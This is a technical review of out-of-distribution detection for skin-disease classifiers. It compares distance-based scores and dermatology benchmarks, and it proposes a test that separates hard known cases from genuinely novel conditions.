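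To choose the better ranking, a dermatology clinic has to know which side the novel cases lie on. It may know this for a few diseases it has seen and left off the list, but not for unlisted conditions in general.

### Features that the classifier never learned

The encoder may not give a new condition distinctive features, because training rewards it only for telling the listed conditions apart. A classifier for eczema, psoriasis and acne could do this using scale, redness and position on the body, without detecting the thin burrows that distinguish scabies. It might then give a scabies image the same features as an eczema image, so the distance from the eczema mean would be small.

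Li and colleagues produced this failure on purpose. They trained a ResNet-18 to classify small photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on photographs of dogs. Telling cats from airplanes and trucks doesn't require the features that tell cats from dogs, and the model's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known images with an AUROC of 0.537.

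To find out how common the problem is in larger networks, they trained an "oracle" for each of the four ImageNet-trained models described earlier. An oracle is a linear classifier that learns to separate known from novel images using labelled features of both. No real detector has this advantage, because the novel images it is meant to find aren't available for training. The oracles still failed to separate the two cleanly on the harder sets of novel images. Scaling up helped only slowly, and even the largest model they tried, pretrained on an internet-scale collection, left an error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

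Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong. A linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary, and a curved one may still separate known and novel images that a flat one cannot. The error is strictly irreducible only where the features of known and novel images coincide, as they nearly did for the cats and dogs.

A recent test on skin images gave results almost as poor. *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) used 1,535 dermoscopic images of lesions other than moles and melanomas as the known training set, and treated moles and melanomas as novel. The AUROC was 57.2% for a Mahalanobis score with length-normalised features and 57.4% for a nearest-neighbour score. The paper's own method reached 59.2%, and using the highest class probability as the score gave 49.0%. In the same study, the two distance-based scores exceeded 99.9% when the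 known images were cells from tissue slides and the novel ones came from unrelated medical applications.

The encoder in that test was a general-purpose network not adapted to skin, so a classifier trained on skin images might do better. The known set was also small and mixed. The cause of the low AUROC is unclear from the score alone. The features may have lacked the differences between moles and other lesions, or may have contained those differences in a form that the distance did not reflect.

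### Useful differences among irrelevant ones

A distance score adds up differences across all feature dimensions, so it can miss a difference that appears in only a few. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), Ren, Fort and colleagues simulated features with 1,024 dimensions, only one of which differed between classes, and Mahalanobis distance performed badly.

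A calculation with the same number of dimensions shows why. If all 1,024 features are independent and have variance 1, the squared distance of a known case from its mean averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45. If a novel condition lies 5 units from that mean in one feature and is ordinary in the rest, that feature alone would separate novel from known cases almost without error. But the shift adds only 25 to the average squared distance, roughly half a standard deviation, so the AUROC using all features drops to about 0.65. The highest scores belong largely to cases, known or novel, that are slightly unusual in many irrelevant features at once. A known eczema photographed with an uncommon background, angle and light could easily be one of them.

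Ren and colleagues propose taking the distance to each class and subtracting the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images regardless of class. Features common to all classes contribute about equally to both distances and mostly cancel, so the score depends mainly on features that vary by class.

Li and colleagues measured how much the irrelevant directions worsen detection in practice. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to known and novel features together, and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 leading directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This improved Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed almost the whole gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle, so most of the avoidable error there came from irrelevant directions. Subtracting the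 background distance, as Ren and colleagues suggest, barely changed the results for those models or even worsened them.

The 10 points are an upper estimate of what a clinic could expect, because the researchers chose the directions using the novel images. For one transformer, the 32 directions that worked best for detecting ImageNet-OOD images also made it worse at detecting textures and the plants and animals in the iNaturalist collection. By analogy, directions tuned on rosacea could make a detector worse at finding shingles, which is a reason to be careful with detectors tuned on a few rare diseases.

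### Red ink, black ink

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether images that look more different from the training images get higher OOD scores, as people tend to assume. It used the marks that clinicians leave on skin photographs. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit.

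The researchers sorted images from ISIC, a large public archive of skin-lesion images, by whether they contained ink, a ruler or a colour chart. They trained classifiers only on clean images to tell malignant from benign lesions, and measured how well 40 OOD methods detected the images with ink or charts. They trained 25 versions of each classifier and tried 3,795 settings of the methods in all. They also labelled each mark as similar or dissimilar in colour to the average lesion, which is reddish brown. Red ink counted as similar, and green, purple and black ink as dissimilar.

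Most methods detected the similar marks better than the dissimilar ones. The paper reports a 31.5% higher AUROC for Mahalanobis distance on red ink than on black. With a vision transformer as the classifier, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 79.5% on red ink and 69.4% on the three dissimilar inks combined. A nearest-neighbour score had 82.2% and 70.3%, while the highest class probability stayed at about 69% for both. With a ResNet-18 as the classifier, AUROC was lower on dissimilar marks by an average of 7.1 percentage points for methods based on internal features and 1.5 for confidence-based ones, across the two real sets of skin images (ink and charts).

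The red-ink result rests on only 22 images with red ink and no other, compared with 839 with black and 1,481 with purple. The paper's narrow confidence intervals show how much results change when the classifier is retrained, so they don't account for the small number of images. There were far more images with colour charts, and the gap there was much smaller. With the same transformer, Mahalanobis distance scored 91.5% on similar charts and 91.2% on dissimilar ones. The gap also depends on which layer of the network supplies the features, and at some layers red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black.

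Two further experiments by Anthony and colleagues suggest that the effect is not an accident of the images. In the first, they digitally recoloured only the charts. With a ResNet-18, turning red, orange and yellow charts black lowered the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 96.7% to 93.8%, and giving dissimilar charts the colour of a lesion raised it from 95.4% to 96.1%. In the second, they trained a classifier to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright, and pasted small squares onto the test images. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained the classifier, dark squares were easier to detect.

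Their explanation is based on the division by variance. Skin lesions differ a lot in colour, so colour is likely to lie along directions in which known images vary widely, and Mahalanobis distance gives those directions less weight. Suppose a feature that tracks colour has variance 25 and another has variance 0.25. A mark that moves the image 10 units along the first adds 4 to the squared distance, while a change of 1.5 units along the second adds 9. Anthony and colleagues found that the directions most sensitive to ink colour tended to have high variance, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several methods, but not all.

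Ink marks are an acquisition shift, but the result is still relevant to new conditions because the score is calculated the same way whatever causes the displacement. An unlisted disease with a colour no listed condition has could score low if the listed conditions already vary widely in colour, and a known lesion could score high if it is slightly unusual in a feature that normally varies little. A dermatologist's sense of what is striking about an image is therefore a poor guide to its score.

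Purple and black ink marks were poorly detected, yet they lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 and 9 percentage points respectively. A low score therefore did not mean that the classifier could classify the image reliably.

### Two datasets that training had made alike

How an encoder was trained can matter more than the choice of distance. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz) compared many pretrained encoders and found that the reliability of Mahalanobis scores varies substantially with the pretraining data and later fine-tuning. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (Tran, 2026) examined an extreme case in dermatology.

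The classifiers in Tran's audit learned to identify eight classes of lesion from dermoscopic images in ISIC 2018. Their training also included clinical photographs from PAD-UFES-20, without the diagnoses. One part of the network learned to predict from the lesion features which dataset an image came from, while the encoder learned to make those predictions fail. Developers use this technique, domain-adversarial training, to make a classifier rely on the lesion rather than the camera. Some versions also had a penalty meant to separate information about the lesion from information about its context. Tran compared three strengths of this penalty (none, moderate and strong) across 13 trained models, each with 16 lesion features.

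The clinical photographs scored lower than new dermoscopic images from ISIC, although they should have scored higher if distance measured unfamiliarity. Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.40, which is worse than guessing, and the median distance was smaller for the photographs in all 13 models. In the models without the penalty, the median squared distance was 8.6 for the PAD-UFES-20 photographs and 13.5 for the ISIC test images. A threshold on this score would therefore have flagged a larger share of the ISIC images, which were the familiar kind, than of the photographs.

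Other scores did no better. A nearest-neighbour score with k = 10 reached an AUROC of 0.41, and a cosine score, which compares only the directions of feature vectors, came within 0.01 of that. Energy reached 0.45. The penalty changed the shape of the feature space, raising the ratio of its largest to smallest variance from about 75 to about 5,300, but the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance hardly changed.

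The same 16 features nevertheless contained information about which dataset an image came from. Tran trained three simple classifiers, known as probes, to identify the dataset from these features and tested them on held-out images. The AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.81, depending on the probe and the strength of the penalty. The two linear probes reached at most 0.75, while a random forest, which can draw more complicated boundaries, reached at least 0.80 each time. This supports the reservation about Li and colleagues' linear oracle that a flat boundary can understate what the features contain. Like that oracle, the probes needed labelled examples from both groups they had to separate, which a clinic will have for a second camera but not for a disease it has not yet encountered.

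The 0.40 was measured after adversarial training had deliberately hidden the difference between these two datasets, so it shouldn't be read as the usual performance of distance-based scores on skin images. Tran also tested one ordinary ResNet-50 without this training, and there the distance-based scores averaged 0.83 and the probes 0.98 or more. Because this was a single model that also differed in architecture, number of features (2,048) and other training details, the comparison can't establish how much of the failure is due to the adversarial training. Tran doesn't fully explain why the 0.40 result was below 0.5 rather than at it.

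The audit also tested a change of device, not new conditions. A low score for a clinical photograph is an error if the purpose is to detect unfamiliar cameras, but a clinic would want a low score if the classifier diagnoses clinical photographs as well as dermoscopic ones, which was the aim of the adversarial training. Tran measured only how well the scores separated the datasets, not whether they identified the images that the classifier got wrong.

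## What the dermatology benchmarks test

An AUROC depends on the choice of known and novel images as much as on the score. In Tran's audit, the known and novel images came from different devices, so a high AUROC would have meant only that the score could detect a change of device. The benchmark of Guha Roy and colleagues at Google is closer to the clinical question. Its known and novel cases come from the same 17 sites and the same kind of camera, so recognizing the site or camera would help a detector little.

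### The Google benchmark

The benchmark splits its 14,427 cases into three parts.

| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known conditions | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Known cases | 8,854 | 1,251 | 1,192 |
| Rarer conditions | 68 | 66 | 65 |
| Cases of rarer conditions | 1,111 | 1,082 | 937 |

The 26 known conditions appear in every part, but each of the 199 rarer ones appears in only one. For example, infected eczema is in the training part, scabies in the validation part, and rosacea and shingles in the test part. No patient appears in more than one part. The researchers also gave each part a similar range of skin types and a similar mix of harmless and dangerous rare conditions.

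Developers can use the rarer conditions in the first two parts to train a detector and choose its settings. If rosacea were in both the training and test parts, the detector could learn what rosacea looks like, and its result would not show how well it detects diseases missing from its training. In a clinic, some patients with unlisted conditions will have one that the developers had examples of, so Guha Roy and colleagues think the benchmark may underestimate performance in use.

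Two baseline scores from a classifier trained only on known cases, the highest class probability and Mahalanobis distance, had AUROCs of 72.1% and 68.1%, respectively.

Guha Roy and colleagues attribute the weak Mahalanobis result to too little data. The mean and covariance matrix for 512 features have more than 260,000 entries, and some listed conditions have too few cases to estimate them reliably. They say the method works well on most public benchmarks because the classes there are balanced. This explanation is plausible, but they present it as a belief rather than a finding. The conditions normally share one covariance matrix, and there are about 17 known training cases per feature. That is enough to compute the matrix, though the common conditions dominate it. Irrelevant features, or features that the encoder never learned, would also lower the AUROC. In the test by Di Salvo and colleagues,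 Mahalanobis distance did better than the highest class probability, so neither score is consistently better on skin images.

The best system, the five-model combination that reached 83.0%, was also trained on the 1,111 cases of rarer conditions, with a penalty called the hierarchical outlier detection loss. The gain depended on having many rare conditions. A single model rose only from 72.1% to 73.1% with 230 cases of 17 conditions, but reached 79.4% with all 68 conditions. On this benchmark, a developer with no labelled rare cases can expect a result nearer to 72% than 83%.

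### Results by risk and skin type

Dermatologists rated the risk of each novel condition in the test set by the worst harm it could do if untreated. The researchers calculated the best system's AUROC for each risk level, and separately for each group of skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from 1 (palest) to 6 (darkest).

| Subgroup | Known cases | Novel cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
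| High risk | 1,192 | 64 | 89.2% |
| Medium risk | 1,192 | 296 | 81.4% |
| Low risk | 1,192 | 577 | 83.3% |
| Skin types 1 and 2 | 209 | 127 | 82.9% |
| Skin type 3 | 364 | 249 | 84.3% |
| Skin type 4 | 333 | 215 | 84.8% |
| Skin types 5 and 6 | 28 | 18 | 94.3% |

The high-risk result is encouraging, since those conditions are the most important for a clinic to catch. With only 64 cases, though, the margin of error is about 5 points either way by a standard approximation.

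The 94.3% for the darkest skin is much less certain. A simpler combination of five models scored 77.3% on the same 46 cases, so the best system appears to be 17 points better. But each of the 18 novel cases can change the AUROC by up to 5.6 points, so ranking four of them differently could account for the whole gain. The researchers warn against drawing firm conclusions here. They had skin types for only 1,543 of the 2,129 test cases.

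None of these subgroups separates easy known cases from hard ones. The three risk levels share the same 1,192 known cases, so differences between them come only from the novel cases.

### Which cases the false positive rate counts

The best system's FPR95 of 61.4% is less useful because the paper doesn't say which class is positive. Another measure in the same tables explicitly treats known cases as positive, as do Liang and colleagues, whom the paper cites. But the paper's later analysis uses "outlier recall", the share of novel cases that the system catches, and it also cites *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, which treats out-of-distribution images as positive.

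The reported FPR95 does not show which definition the paper used. If the scores of known and novel cases followed normal distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of 83.0% would give an FPR95 of about 62% under either definition. This system's false alarm rate and miss rate may therefore be similar at their respective thresholds. Other scores may behave differently. For the Mahalanobis baseline, the same calculation gives 84%, but the paper reports 90.4%. The baseline's scores therefore probably do not follow such distributions, and the two definitions could give quite different results.

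### Hard known cases that the test set lacks or hides

The researchers removed cases with several conditions or several primary diagnoses "for simplicity". The reference diagnosis combined the opinions of several dermatologists, so a case would probably have been removed if they were split evenly between eczema and psoriasis. Such cases resemble the images with several valid labels that Li and colleagues found hard to tell from novel ones. A clinic can't remove them in advance, so its false alarm rate would probably be higher than the benchmark's.

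The remaining known cases count equally towards a single AUROC, whether they are easy or hard. The best system's 83.0% could therefore come from 93% on the known cases it names correctly and 50%, the level of guessing, on those it misnames, as in the split worked out earlier, or from 83% on both groups.

The cut-off of 100 cases also makes some of the "novel" conditions debatable. Melanocytic nevus is on the list, but atypical nevus counts as a rare condition in the training part, so a detector trained on it learns to treat some moles as unlisted. Comedones (blackheads and whiteheads, which are typical of acne) count as novel in the test set, even though acne is on the list and a clinician might accept it as an answer for them. The novel test conditions also include osteoarthritis, a joint disease, and the AUROC averages over all of these conditions.

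Finally, novel cases make up 44% of the test set, compared with about 20% of the source data, because the test set takes about a tenth of the known cases but 30% of the rarer, novel ones. AUROC does not depend on this mix, but the share of flagged cases that are novel does. If a threshold catches 95% of novel cases and flags 61.4% of known ones, 55% of the flagged cases in the test set would be novel. That figure would fall to 28% if only 20% of all cases were novel.

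The test set's mix of known and novel conditions also makes hard known cases look less important than they are. Known cases that the system misdiagnoses make up 23% of the cases it cannot diagnose correctly, and the rest are novel conditions. If 20% of the test cases were novel and accuracy on known cases stayed the same, misdiagnosed known cases would make up 49%.

### The unknown class in ISIC 2019

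The best-known public test with unlisted skin conditions is the 2019 challenge of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), in which algorithms called 47.1% of unlisted images malignant. Combalia reports that the organisers supplied 25,331 dermoscopic training images of eight conditions. Most came from two collections, HAM10000 from Vienna and BCN20000 from Barcelona. Entrants labelled 8,238 test images and could answer "unknown", but had no training images for that class. According to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, 2,047 of the test images, about a quarter, belonged to the unknown class.

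In a comparison with 18 dermatologists, the algorithms correctly labelled 6% of the images of unlisted conditions as unlisted, while the dermatologists correctly labelled 26%. The median across all submitted algorithms was 1%.

The scoring may partly explain this result. The organisers ranked entries by balanced accuracy over the nine categories, so a team could lose at most a ninth of the marks, about 11 percentage points, by never answering "unknown". It would lose marks whenever it gave that answer for a hard known case. The best algorithm reached only 63.6%, so teams had more to gain from improving accuracy on the eight listed conditions. The 6% is therefore a poor estimate of how well an OOD score could rank the same images.

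The published results include rare direct evidence of algorithms confusing hard cases with new ones. On average, the top 25 algorithms labelled 8.1% of squamous cell carcinomas as unknown, although this cancer was one of the listed diagnoses. That is higher than the 6% of images of unlisted conditions that algorithms labelled correctly in the comparison with dermatologists. The two figures come from different sets of images, but they give no evidence that the "unknown" label separated new conditions from difficult known ones. The organisers had also excluded borderline melanocytic lesions, growths between mole and melanoma, which would presumably have been among the hardest cases.

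Accuracy reported on the ISIC 2019 test set may exclude unlisted conditions. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, for example, leaves out the unknown images and tests on the remaining 6,191.

### Holding out a listed condition

Researchers can also make a condition new to a model by leaving it out of training. In *Unsupervised Approaches for Out-Of-Distribution Dermoscopic Lesion Detection*, Torop, Ghimire and colleagues (2021) left out dermatofibroma and vascular lesions, each about 1% of the ISIC 2019 training images, and kept the other six conditions as known. They trained their encoder without diagnosis labels, to give similar features to altered versions of the same image and different features to different images.

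The study compared two distance-based scores, the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor. The local outlier factor compares how isolated an image is in the feature space with how isolated its nearest training images are, so images in sparse regions don't automatically get high scores. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing the same two held-out conditions from different sets of known images.

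| Known images | Local outlier factor | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Six conditions, all sources | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Nevi only, all sources | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Six conditions, Vienna | 77.9% | 78.9% |
| Nevi only, Vienna | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| Six conditions, Barcelona | 64.2% | 56.0% |
| Nevi only, Barcelona | 66.4% | 72.1% |

The local outlier factor figures are slightly inflated, because each is the best result from several neighbourhood sizes tried on the test images. Still, the choice of known images clearly matters more than the choice of score. Using only nevi as the known images raises AUROC in every comparison, by as much as 20 points.

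Torop and colleagues suggest that the abundance of nevi in the Vienna data (67% of its training images) produces robust features and a well-defined cluster. Another likely reason is that melanomas, keratoses and carcinomas no longer count as known, so they can't cause false alarms. The researchers also refitted the scores to nevi alone, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. In either case, a detector that does well against nevi may still flag melanomas as new conditions.

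The choice of held-out conditions also affects the result. Di Salvo and colleagues held out moles and melanomas instead and reached only 59.2% in 2026. A held-out-class result therefore applies to one particular set of known and held-out conditions, and is hard to compare with a result for another set.

### A longer list of conditions

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Long-tailed and Fine-grained Skin Lesion Images*, Mehta, Gal and colleagues (2022) built a harder test from 208,287 dermoscopic images of 65 conditions, collected by a teledermatology service. They kept 45 as known conditions and held out 20 of the rarest. Of the known conditions, six had more than 10,000 images each, 17 had between 500 and 10,000, and 22 had fewer than 500.

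A plain classifier had an AUROC of 65.7% on this test, and the best method reached 71.1%. The same method reached 76.4% on ISIC 2019 with the two conditions that Torop and colleagues held out.

Many of the known conditions in the larger test are hard to classify. The plain classifier's accuracy was 67% on the six common conditions, 38% on the middle group and 37% on the rare ones. But the 22 rare known conditions make up at most about 5% of the collection. False alarms on them therefore have little effect on an AUROC that counts every image equally.

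One experiment suggests that poorly learned known conditions contribute to the problem. Blending pairs of training images, one from the middle group and one from the rare group, barely changed overall accuracy (from 60.6% to 61.0%), but it raised accuracy on the middle group from 38% to 55% and AUROC from 65.7% to 68.8%. Blending only images of common conditions lowered accuracy on rare conditions to 25% and AUROC to 64.2%, even though overall accuracy rose slightly. The differences in AUROC are small and the paper gives no margins of error for them, but they are what one would expect if hard known conditions were causing false alarms.

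The researchers also added "unusual" outside images, including blurred or hair-covered lesions. Their best method detected these with an AUROC of 82.7%. But a blurred picture of a listed condition is a hard known case, so this part of the test rewards a detector for flagging images that would be false alarms in a search for new conditions.

The main tests compare as follows.

| Test | Known set | Novel set | Best result |
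|---|---|---|---|
| Google benchmark | 26 conditions | 65 rarer conditions | AUROC 83.0% (Guha Roy and colleagues) |
| ISIC 2019 challenge | 8 conditions | Images of other diagnoses | 6% correctly labelled unknown, for algorithms as a group (Combalia) |
| ISIC 2019, two conditions held out | 6 conditions | Dermatofibroma and vascular lesions | AUROC 76.4% (Mehta and colleagues) |
| Teledermatology collection | 45 conditions | 20 of the rarest conditions | AUROC 71.1% (Mehta and colleagues) |

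These results date from 2021 and 2022, and newer encoders may do better. The order of the rows does not show which method is best, because the image types and lists of conditions differ and the Google system's training data included rare cases.

### Dataset differences that pass for novelty

Torop and colleagues also tested whether their detector could distinguish Vienna images from Barcelona images. They fitted the local outlier factor to Vienna images and treated Barcelona images of the same six conditions as out-of-distribution. The AUROC was 95.6%, far above the 67.5% for new conditions. With only nevi, it was 96.1%, so a different mix of diagnoses can't explain the result.

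*Skin lesion classification using ensembles of multi-resolution EfficientNets with meta data* notes that the sources also used different resolutions and protocols for preparing the images. If a benchmark took its known conditions from Vienna and its novel ones from Barcelona, a detector could therefore score about 96% without responding to the disease at all. ISIC 2019 may have a milder version of this problem. Combalia gives accuracy on Barcelona images with and without the unlisted categories but only one figure for Vienna, which suggests that the unlisted images came largely from Barcelona.

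A related problem is that detectors trained on outside images may score well partly because they have seen other images from the test dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, trained detectors on half of an outside dataset and tested them on the other half, as researchers commonly do. They then trained the detectors on other outside datasets and tested them on the same images. The drop in AUROC shows how much of the original result depended on having seen that dataset.

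On CIFAR-100, a collection of small everyday photographs in 100 classes, a linear detector using all the features fell from 94.5% to 74.7%. A score that used no outside images reached 80.8%, so learning from outside data made the detector worse at recognising an unfamiliar dataset. On ImageNet, the linear detector fell from 98.9% to 91.7%, still above the 89.1% reached by the score without outside images.

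The explanation is geometric. First rescale the features so that known images vary equally in every direction. A linear detector then works along an arrow from the average known image towards the average outside image. If the arrow points at the dataset used for testing, the separation is the full distance between the averages, L. If it points at other outside datasets, in a direction that differs by an angle θ, the separation is L cos θ, so the loss is

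L − L cos θ = L(1 − cos θ).

If L is 3 standard deviations and the angle is 60 degrees, the separation falls from 3 to 1.5 standard deviations, which lowers AUROC from about 98% to 86% for normally distributed scores. Across 274 combinations of features and networks, the losses predicted by this formula had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured losses.

The loss was much larger when the detector's inputs identified which known class an image was near. Lee and Kang gave one detector the distances to the known classes in a fixed order, and another the same distances sorted by size. With 13 inputs each, the first lost 11.5 points on ImageNet and the second lost 2.3. By analogy, a skin detector trained with rosacea as its outside condition could learn to flag images near acne. It would then flag unusual acne and be no better at finding shingles.

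The experiments used no medical images, and scores such as the highest class probability don't learn from outside data. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset caused no measurable loss. The best Google system, by contrast, learns from rare cases. It is tested on conditions that were not in its training data, which guards against it simply recognising a disease it has seen. But all the cases come from one collection, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much of the benefit of training on rare conditions would remain at another clinic.

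*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) found a similar dependence in medical images. The detector it tests combines Mahalanobis distances from several network layers, using weights learned from one outside dataset. The weights changed substantially with the dataset. Early layers were more useful for some medical shifts and intermediate layers for others, so weights that suited one shift could work poorly for another.

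### Why irrelevant images are easy

Tests with irrelevant images have the same weakness more severely, because almost any feature of the picture can show that it is irrelevant. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical-imaging company VUNO, compared how well a neural network and a much simpler classifier told retinal photographs from other images. The simpler classifier used 39 hand-designed measurements, of which the most influential were how round the visible area was, whether the corners were dark, and how smooth the texture was. Both reached an AUROC of 1.000, and the simpler one was 99.9% accurate on the external test set even when images were shrunk to an eighth of their width and height.

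None of those measurements concerns disease. The external test was also not fully independent, because the paper lists the same skin and endoscopy collections as both training and external data. The result is useful for keeping chest X-rays out of an eye-screening system, but it is not evidence that a detector could recognise an unlisted eye disease.

In skin imaging, too, unrelated images are easier to detect than new conditions. Mehta and colleagues' best method had an AUROC of 99.6% on everyday photographs, compared with 71.1% on the held-out conditions. But the plain classifier had an AUROC of only 73.2% on the everyday photographs, so a clinic would still need to check that its detector rejects them.

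### Newer medical benchmarks

OpenMIBOOD, a recent large benchmark for medical images, includes tissue slides and surgical video. Krumpl and colleagues report that methods that do well on everyday photographs often do markedly worse on it, so ImageNet results are a poor basis for choosing a skin detector. But one of its tasks uses two collections of surgical video, PhaKIR as the known set and Cholec80 as the near-OOD set. Differences in how hospitals record operations could help detectors separate the two, much as differences between hospitals do for the Vienna and Barcelona images.

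The main comparison by Krumpl and colleagues averages AUROC over datasets, types of out-of-distribution image and network architectures. This average can rise because a detector gets better at finding new classes or because it stops flagging hard known images, and a clinic would want to know which.

Among the skin studies, Mehta and colleagues come closest to separating hard known cases from new conditions. They plot the classifier's confidence for common, middle and rare known conditions and for novel ones, and find that their method works partly by raising confidence on the middle and rare groups. But like Torop and colleagues, they report one AUROC for all known images. On the Google benchmark, researchers could calculate a separate AUROC for hard known cases without new images, by comparing the 937 novel cases with the roughly 280 known cases that the system misclassifies.

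## Building a test that separates hard cases from new conditions

A developer can measure how far an OOD score confuses hard known cases with new conditions using much the same images as a standard benchmark. The extra work is deciding which known cases are hard before anyone has looked at the scores. The steps, in order, are:

1. Fix the list of known conditions, including borderline names. If melanocytic nevus is on the list, decide whether an atypical nevus counts as known.
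2. Label each known test case as easy or hard without using the OOD score.
3. Split the known test cases into those two groups.
4. Calculate an AUROC for each group against the same novel cases.
5. Choose the threshold on separate validation cases, apply it to the test cases, and look at what it flags.

If the hardness label came from the score being tested, the result would be circular. Suppose a developer calls a known case hard when its highest class probability is below 0.6, then tests a score based on the same probability. Every hard case would score higher than every easy one, so the hard group would have a lower AUROC however good the score was. Both groups also need the same novel cases, because some novel conditions are harder to detect than others. If the developer tested hard cases against rosacea and easy ones against shingles, a gap between the AUROCs might arise only because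 rosacea is harder to detect.

### Four ways to label a case as hard

| Hardness label | What it requires | What else it picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier error | A reference diagnosis | Wrong reference diagnoses and the quirks of one classifier |
| Disagreement among dermatologists | Several independent diagnoses per case | Careless or inconsistent labelling |
| Few training images | A count for each condition | Rare conditions that are easy to recognise |
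| Poor image quality | A quality grade or a blur measurement | Changes of camera or clinic |

Classifier error is the easiest way to label hard cases, but the labels change with the classifier. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that a method that alters the classifier also alters the errors used to test the method. A method that makes the classifier worse might add errors that are easy to detect, and so appear better. The labels also depend on luck, because a classifier that has to guess between eczema and psoriasis will be right on about half of such images, and those images will count as easy.

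Using several classifiers that were not trained on the test cases reduces both problems. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five types of network on ISIC 2019 and found 823 images that all five misclassified. If each network's errors had fallen on images at random, all five would have shared between zero and about three misclassified images.

Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then looked at 190 of the hard images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. Their majority diagnosis matched the reference label for 29.6% of the hard images and 66.2% of the others. The hard group contained more melanomas, but the gap was no smaller when each condition was given equal weight (about 23% against 66%). The dermatologists also agreed with one another less on the hard images, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.275 compared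 with 0.456 for the others, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Those accuracy figures cover only 152 of the 190 hard images and 74 of the 80 others, because the researchers dropped some images, including those without a majority diagnosis. The true gap may therefore be wider. Errors shared by several networks do seem to reflect something in the image, though the dermatologists' majority was also wrong on a third of the images that every network found easy. The study compared two extremes, but a real test set also has images that some networks get right and others get wrong, which could form a middle group.

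All images of a condition share the same rarity in training, so rarity can't separate a typical dermatofibroma from a confusing one. A rare condition can also be easy to recognise. Vascular lesions make up about 1% of the ISIC 2019 training images, yet the dermatologists recognised all ten in the easy group and two of the three in the hard group, and the networks did well on them too.

Poor image quality explains some hard cases, but probably not most. The dermatologists had trouble with 18 of the 270 images because of blur or other defects. Cino and colleagues call quality a "primary driver" of the shared errors in their abstract, but in their conclusion they say only that it partially explains them, which fits 18 images better. An automatic blur measurement was a rough substitute for human grading. At one setting, it caught 83% of the images the dermatologists had called poor but also rejected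 37% of the good ones.

Discarding poor photographs can also remove much of the test set. SCIN is a public collection of skin photographs taken by patients. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) started with 716 SCIN cases that three dermatologists had reviewed, and all three considered the images gradable in only 318. A clinic that accepts patients' photographs will receive poor ones too, so they belong in the test as a separate group.

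Any grouping based on recorded information will miss some weaknesses. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that performance can fall because of image properties absent from clinical records. The main protection is looking at the flagged images.

### How often dermatologists disagree

Dermatologists often disagree, and their disagreement is closest to what people ordinarily mean by a hard case. It also doesn't depend on any classifier. The Google benchmark's reference diagnoses come from a voting procedure, described in *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019), that combines the ranked diagnoses of three dermatologists. Voting raised reproducibility from 0.62 for individual dermatologists to 0.73 for panels, but a second panel would still give a different answer in some cases.

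*Closing the AI generalization gap* (Rikhye et al., 2024) grouped cases by how many of three dermatologists agreed on the diagnosis. In one of its two datasets, CLIN, all three agreed on 29.5% of cases, two agreed on another 29.5%, and all three differed on 40.7%. The patient counts in the paper's table don't match these percentages, but the widths of the confidence intervals do, so the percentages are probably right. The AI system's top three answers included the reference diagnosis in 82% of cases where all three dermatologists agreed, 75% where two agreed, and 63% where all three differed. In the other dataset, PAT, the figures were 72%, 76% and 62%, so the cases on which all three agreed were not clearly the easiest for the AI.

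Three opinions are also too few to identify hard cases reliably. If 70% of dermatologists would call a rash eczema and 30% would call it psoriasis, three chosen at random will all agree 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), and the case will then count as easy.

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) measured uncertainty more finely on the collection the Google benchmark comes from. In one example, six dermatologists assessed a photograph of a skin lesion. One gave melanoma as the only diagnosis, while another didn't mention melanoma and suggested an angiokeratoma (a benign growth of blood vessels) or an atypical nevus.

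The researchers used a statistical model to draw 1,000 sets of probabilities for the possible conditions, all compatible with the dermatologists' written opinions, instead of reducing those opinions to one label. The certainty of a diagnosis is the share of draws in which it ranks first. For at least a quarter of cases, even the most certain diagnosis was well below 100%. Across the draws, a classifier's measured accuracy varied by up to 4%. The figure of a quarter depends on how reliable the researchers assume each dermatologist to be. They chose a medium setting, and assuming complete reliability would make every case appear certain.

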